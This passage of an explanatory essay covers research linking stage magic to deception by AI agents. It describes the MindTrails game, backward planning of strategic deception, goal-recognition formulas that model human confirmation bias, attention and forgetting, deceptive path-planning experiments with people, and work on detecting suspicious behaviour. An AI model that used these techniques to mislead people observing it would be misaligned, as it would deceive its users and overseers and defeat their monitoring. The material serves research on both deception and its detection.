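The other weakness is more serious, because the formula also fits ordinary surprises. Someone remembers putting milk in the fridge and expects to find it there, but sees that it has gone. Their belief and their expectation contradict each other, yet they simply conclude that somebody drank the milk. The formula includes the contradiction but not how hard it is to give up either side. Smith and colleagues address this in their discussion of evidence, where they say that the spectator must be unable to reject either state. Most of their answer to the original question is therefore in the informal part of the paper.

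Philosophers have also questioned whether the spectator holds contradictory beliefs at all. Leddington, in *Arts of the Impossible*, recalled a magician in a Chicago bar who opened a zipped compartment in a wallet and took out a card that Leddington had just signed. Leddington knew it was a trick but could not see how it could be one. He explains such experiences by alief, an automatic reaction that can conflict with belief, as when people on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe they are safe but feel that they are not. Cavedon-Taylor, in *Magic, Alief and Make-Believe*, thinks ordinary perception may be enough to explain the experience, since the magician looks as if he is flying while the audience believes that people can't fly. On this view, the audience also plays along with the pretence that nothing is hidden. Leddington (2025), in *Magic, Illusion, and Alief*, replied that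 explaining the reaction by belief would make audiences irrational, and that imagination would weaken the tension they feel.

Both agree that the audience doesn't believe in the magic, which counts against Smith and colleagues' description of the spectator as someone with "two inconsistent beliefs". Once she sees the coins pointing away, she surely stops believing that they point towards her. But she may still believe that they used to, that the magician only moved the paper, and that coins don't move by themselves. These beliefs can't all be true given what she sees, and she can't tell which one is wrong. Put this way, the account fits Leddington's experience quite well. It also explains why the final triangle in Turnabout seems impossible to her when it looks normal to anyone who missed the first five steps. Perception alone doesn't explain that difference.

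According to an abstract in the Science of Magic Association's *Scientific Program* (2019), Smith, Kuhn, Sonenberg, Dignum and Kirley studied people's reactions to an app that appeared to perform magic tricks, which worked either automatically or with secret human help. The reactions ranged from unsurprised acceptance to "No Way" moments. One possible reason is that people have less firm expectations about what an app can't do. That would fit the definition, since there is no contradiction without a firm Φ, but the researchers presented this as a study of reactions, not a test of the logic.

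### What carries over to covert deception

A magician ends by showing people that they have been deceived, but a covert deceiver usually needs the victim never to suspect it. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, lists this difference among the limits of magic as a model for security work. It also points out that magicians perform to a largely passive audience and want to influence what people understand, whereas security work often aims to change what they do.

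A covert deceiver therefore has the least use for the definition of impossibility. Dignum and Sonenberg's notation calls the opposite condition "confirmation", which means that the spectator's beliefs agree with her expectations. At steps 4 and 5 of Turnabout, the spectator is wrong about the coins, but everything seems normal to her. A covert deceiver wants to stop at that point, without ever taking the paper away.

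Most of the method up to that point carries over. The deceiver still has to keep two sequences of events in mind and make one pass for the other. Naturalness, focus and incidental actions are as useful to a spy as to a magician. In the 1950s the CIA hired the magician John Mulholland to teach young officers sleight of hand for passing things to each other unnoticed. The preference for implication also carries over. In one ploy that CREST describes, a spectator "accidentally" glimpses a card as the magician puts it down, and doesn't notice the magician exchange it for another. A false battle plan that the enemy seems to have found by luck works the same way.

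Clarity matters in only some deceptions outside magic. A magician needs the audience to remember the earlier events well, because the final contradiction depends on them. A deceiver who wants to plant a particular false belief, for instance with a decoy convoy, also needs the victim to notice the evidence for it. But a deceiver who only wants to hide something may be better off if the victim remembers very little.

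The four relationships still apply, but perceptual equivalence offers less protection against discovery. It works in Turnabout because the spectator politely leaves the paper alone for a few seconds. An opponent can investigate, possibly for days, so a lasting deception needs structural equivalence or a good reason for the opponent not to look. But many strategic deceptions don't have to last. The opponent who sends all his troops to the northern bridge will discover the mistake when the attack comes from the south, too late to move them back.

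## How could an agent deceive a person who can see everything it does?

The coin trick Turnabout needs a skilled magician, but also identical coins and something to hide them. In "The role of environments in affording deceptive behaviour" (2021), Smith, Kirley, Sonenberg and Dignum similarly argued that researchers should study the environments in which deceptive AI agents act, as well as how the agents reason.

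Sonenberg and her colleagues took an ecological view, in which an affordance is an action that an environment makes possible for an agent. Affordances also depend on the agent. A cupboard affords hiding to a small child but not to an adult. An agent that understood human psychology perfectly could still make little use of it to deceive people in a world with nowhere to hide anything.

### MindTrails

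The four researchers designed MindTrails to put this idea into practice, and Ruilin Liu and Peta Masters built the game. Masters and colleagues used the game as an example in their own work. They found standard test problems, such as finding a route across a grid, too simple for this purpose.

The agent tries to connect any two of several anchors on a grid with an unbroken trail of red tokens. Its human opponent tries to work out which two the agent has chosen, and blocks the squares the trail will need. The agent uses two shuttles to collect tokens of four colours from the edge of the board and deliver them. The opponent can see a token's colour while a shuttle carries it and as it lands, but afterwards all the tokens look alike. When an empty shuttle passes over a token, the token's colour briefly shows again.

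These rules let the agent do several things that magicians do. It can use both shuttles at once, so that the opponent watches one and misses the other. It can put red tokens near the wrong anchors early in the game, then send its empty shuttles back over them to remind the opponent that those tokens are red. The shuttles have to leave the board anyway, so the reminder looks accidental. Magicians call this kind of glimpse a convincer. In Dai Vernon's trick Triumph, the magician seems to shuffle face-up cards into face-down ones, then cuts the pack a few times so that the spectator notices some of each, apparently by chance.

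Masters and colleagues call the game fully observable because the opponent can see every action. But the opponent has to remember the colours of tokens that are now face down, so one who took notes would be much harder to fool.

The 2021 chapter describes MindTrails as work in progress. The team planned an experiment in which people would play the game against a deceptive agent, but none of the project's nine publications appears to report one.

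### Single deceptions and long plans

In MindTrails, a false belief is useful to the agent only if it leads the opponent to block the wrong squares. Many other deceptive agents have no such further aim. *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems* (Benke, Papasimeon and Miller, 2021) uses the MindTrails chapter's phrase "singular acts of deception" for work in which an agent simply makes an action or plan as deceptive as possible by some measure. Such an agent succeeds if the observer guesses its goal less accurately. Military deception usually extends over many coordinated steps that serve a larger goal. The paper's examples include the Trojan Horse and Operation Mincemeat.

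Benke and colleagues proposed that an agent should plan an extended deception backwards from what it wants the opponent to do. For the war-game program that wants to attack in the south, the steps would be:

1. The agent imagines that the opponent is cooperative and asks what they would do to help. They would leave the southern bridge undefended.
2. It works out what the real opponent would have to believe to do the same thing. They would have to expect an attack in the north.
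3. It looks for "deceptive affordances", meaning features of the situation that it could use to create this belief. For instance, the opponent's scouts may be able to see only the northern road.
4. It makes a plan that uses them, carries it out and revises it as the opponent responds.

This procedure also gives the agent a reason not to deceive, because an ordinary planner will choose a way to reach its goal that takes less effort than deception if there is one. But Benke and colleagues wrote a position paper and had not built the agent. They left open how a program would find affordances that nobody had listed for it in advance, which is probably the hardest part.

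### A model of an observer who makes mistakes

An agent that plans in this way has to predict what a person will conclude from its actions. Masters, Kirley and Smith developed a method for this, extended goal recognition, without Sonenberg as a co-author. They started from an existing method that assumes people take efficient routes to their goals. For each possible goal, it calculates how far out of the way the agent has gone:

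costdif(g) = optc(s, o, g) − optc(s, g)

Here optc means the lowest possible cost, s is the starting point, o is what the observer has seen and g is the goal. The first term is the cost of the cheapest route to g that includes everything seen so far, and the second is the cost of the cheapest route of all. The method then turns these differences into probabilities:

Pr(g | o) = α · e^(−β · costdif(g)) · Prob(g)

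Prob(g) is the prior probability, or how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The constant α makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how much a detour changes them.

As an invented example, suppose Ana is walking through a city of square blocks. A café is ten blocks east of her. A bank is two blocks east and eight north, so it is also ten blocks away. She walks four blocks east, which leaves her six blocks from the café and ten from the bank. Her cost difference is 4 + 6 − 10 = 0 for the café and 4 + 10 − 10 = 4 for the bank. If β is 1 and the priors are equal, the probability that she is going to the café is 98%. She then walks two blocks north, which leaves her eight blocks from each place. Both cost differences are now 4, so the probabilities return to 50%. When she reaches the bank, its probability is almost 100%.

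#### Confirmation bias

Masters and colleagues made two changes so that the model would cling to its first impression, as people often do. They replaced the fixed prior with the probability from the previous step, and they made β a measure of the observer's confidence:

β = e^(optc(oₜ₋₁, ĝ) − optc(oₜ, ĝ) − optc(oₜ₋₁, oₜ))

In this formula, ĝ is the goal that seemed most likely at the previous step, and oₜ₋₁ and oₜ are the last two observations. β is 1 if the agent has moved straight towards ĝ, and gets closer to 0 the further the agent strays.

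Suppose an observer starts out thinking the café is very slightly more likely and sees Ana only at the three points above. After four blocks, the observer is 98% sure of the café. After the turn north, the evidence favours neither place, so the observer remains 98% sure. When Ana appears at the bank, she has gone so far from the expected route that β is e^(8 − 16 − 8), or about one ten-millionth. The new evidence therefore has almost no effect, and the observer is still 98% sure she is going to the café.

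Masters and colleagues obtained a similar result in their own example, in which an agent zigzags between two false goals before ending at the real one. When it arrives, the ordinary method rates the real goal as the most likely, at 49%, but the extended model still gives 95.5% to the false goal that the agent approached first. Earlier researchers had calculated a distance from the real goal within which an observer was bound to rate it the most likely, but that limit does not hold for the kind of observer that the extended model describes.

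Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, doesn't require the updated priors, although Masters and colleagues presented them as a more careful use of it. The cost difference already covers the whole walk, so multiplying it by the previous answer counts the early part of the walk again at every step. This repeated counting is a bias that the researchers added to the model, though it may still describe stubborn people well.

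The result also depends on how often the observer looks. Under the same formulas, someone who watched Ana block by block would switch their guess to the bank one block before she got there, because several small surprises count for more than one large one. It seems odd that a person who saw her standing at the bank would be harder to convince that she was going there, although some people might assume she had only stopped on the way.

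Masters and colleagues cite an experiment by Vered and others that gives some independent evidence for the general pattern. People in the experiment ruled out goals too quickly, committed to one too early and stuck with it when they should have judged it less likely.

#### Selective attention

The ordinary method records everything that happens in view. The extended model separates potential observations, all the events the observer could notice at a given moment, from recalled observations, those available later. At each step the observer stores only the event with the highest product of two numbers.

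Comparative magnitude measures how noticeable an event is beside the others happening at the same time. An explosion has a greater magnitude than a firework, and a firework a greater magnitude than a cough. Relevance measures how much sense the event makes, given what the observer remembers:

rel(o) = the highest value, over all goals g, of optc(s, g) / optc(s, remembered observations + o, g)

Here s is the first point the observer remembers. An event on an efficient route to some known goal has a relevance of 1, and a detour has a lower relevance.

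A deceiver can therefore hide one sequence of events behind another. In one of the paper's examples, an agent takes a roundabout path to its real goal while staging a direct path to a false one, perhaps with the help of a noisy confederate. Events on the false path have a relevance of 1 at each of three steps, compared with 0.80, 0.60 and 0.58 on the real path. Even if both paths are equally noticeable, the observer stores only the false one and ends up 98.5% sure of the false goal. People can surely take in more than one event at a time, so the model exaggerates the effect. But the example shows that a decoy needs to make sense as well as attract attention.

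Relevance also depends on which goals the observer has thought of. If the real goal isn't among them, the evidence for it looks irrelevant. Masters and colleagues suggest this helps explain why magicians rarely repeat a trick or announce how it will end.

#### Memory decay

At every step, the model multiplies the magnitude of each stored observation by a decay factor δ, which is less than 1, and deletes the observation once its magnitude falls below a threshold. For example, with a starting magnitude of 1, a δ of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, the observer would forget the event after six steps. The later version of the model also multiplies δ by the event's relevance, so less relevant events fade faster. With a relevance of 0.5, the observer would forget the same event after two steps.

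Forgetting misleads the observer most when they forget where the agent started, because every cost difference depends on that starting point. In the card trick Do As I Do, the magician and a spectator each choose a card, then swap and shuffle two packs until the spectator no longer remembers which pack her card came from. She then tries to explain the trick from the wrong starting point.

Masters and colleagues combined all these effects in a worked example from MindTrails, with six possible pairs of anchors. After two turns, the ordinary method correctly ranked the real pair highest, with a probability of 0.21. The extended model ranked a false pair highest, at 0.30, and put the real one at 0.16. That is enough to make an opponent block the wrong squares, but 0.30 is far from the near-certainty in the path examples. The researchers called these results indicative and said that they had not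 yet formally tested the model. The psychological effects are well established, but the formulas for them are the researchers' own choices.

### Hiding a destination from people

The project's map experiment, with 69 forewarned participants, tested a simpler kind of deception. Liu and colleagues, again without Sonenberg, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Their agents received a large reward for reaching one destination on a map, so an observer who identified the destination had also identified the reward function. Each agent tried to conceal its reward function in one of two ways.

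The ambiguous agent, like the escort driver in Paris, kept the observer as uncertain as possible while still making progress. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all the options look equally likely. Three equally likely destinations give an entropy of 1.58 bits, while probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% give 0.92 bits. When it no longer made sense to pretend to be heading for one of the false destinations, the agent dropped that destination and kept up the pretence with the others.

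The irrational agent gave weight both to efficient progress and to behaviour that made no sense for any destination. It was the more deceptive of the two agents in computer tests, but some of its routes were more than four times as long as the direct one.

The researchers then showed each participant 38 partial routes, drawn at random from 480. The routes came from an honest agent, the ambiguous agent and two versions of the irrational agent. Each route stopped after 25%, 50% or 75% of the journey, and each map had three or five possible destinations.

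Overall, participants identified the real destination less reliably when the agent was deceptive. After a quarter of the route, however, their accuracy was close to chance (one in three or one in five, depending on the number of destinations). The deceptive agents had a clearer advantage on maps with five destinations. On maps with three, participants who had seen 75% of the route were more accurate against the ambiguous agent than against the honest one, by less than three percentage points. Liu and colleagues attributed that difference to noise, but the ambiguous agent still had no measurable advantage by then.

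*AI Deception* cites this experiment as evidence that strategies learned through deceptive reinforcement learning can fool people. The experiment is good evidence that people can be fooled, but the agents had learned only how to reach each destination, and the researchers wrote the rules that made their routes misleading.

The agents also had no model of the person watching. Participants judged routes on a map, so selective attention and memory probably mattered little. They had no opponent to block and little to lose by guessing wrong. Benke and colleagues count this work among singular acts of deception, which seems fair because the agent reached its destination whatever the participants thought. The experiment therefore did not test the idea behind MindTrails, that an agent could mislead people by predicting what they will overlook and forget.

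It also leaves open what happens when people meet the same deceiver repeatedly. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), which cites both Liu's experiment and extended goal recognition, considers an observer who can learn.

### Using the model to detect deception

A model of how people make mistakes could also help to protect them. Peta Masters has a two-year fellowship to study how AI can identify and mitigate deceptive behaviour, according to King's College London. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which awarded the fellowship in 2024, describes a plan to build a system that reaches the same false conclusions as a person. A second program, the "behavioural deception filter", would examine how the system reached those conclusions and remove the influence of anything that might have manipulated it. In MindTrails, for example, the filter might discount a red token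 that the agent had twice revealed by "accident".

Defenders would then know both what the deceiver was probably doing and what the deceiver wanted them to think. They could pretend to be fooled, which the Academy calls "deceiving the deceiver". *Towards a framework for detecting deceptive contextual and behavioural signals* (2025) develops the same idea, proposing an AI system that can detect deception because it can be deceived. However, people also misread honest behaviour, so a false belief doesn't show that anyone caused it deliberately.

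*Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on when people become suspicious. Thirty participants watched videos of robots in a warehouse and a hospital, and of trucks and planes carrying chemicals. They could mark an agent as suspicious, then stop it, or declare it safe. Some agents went straight to a safe or a dangerous goal. Others loitered near a dangerous goal, kept their goal ambiguous, or followed a "shoe-tying" plan, named after the film detective who stops to tie a shoelace while following someone. An agent with this plan goes halfway to its real goal, turns off towards a random place as if heading there, and repeats this until it is close to the real goal.

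The shoe-tying agents took an average of 30.2 steps before participants marked them as suspicious, compared with 16.2 for agents that went straight to a dangerous goal. Detours make a journey longer, but the deceptive agents also got closer to danger before anyone suspected them, to within 11.6 steps on average instead of 14.7. Participants still marked them as suspicious in 88% of trials and stopped them in 79%, almost as often as the direct agents.

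Participants also marked 23% of the agents with safe goals as suspicious. In the experiment, four of the five kinds of behaviour led towards danger, whereas a real hospital would have very few dangerous robots. If one robot in a thousand were dangerous, a guard with the same error rates would raise about 230 false alarms for each real threat. An automatic filter would need to be much more accurate. Masters and colleagues have so far produced examples of suspicious behaviour that could help train such a filter, but have left building it to future work.
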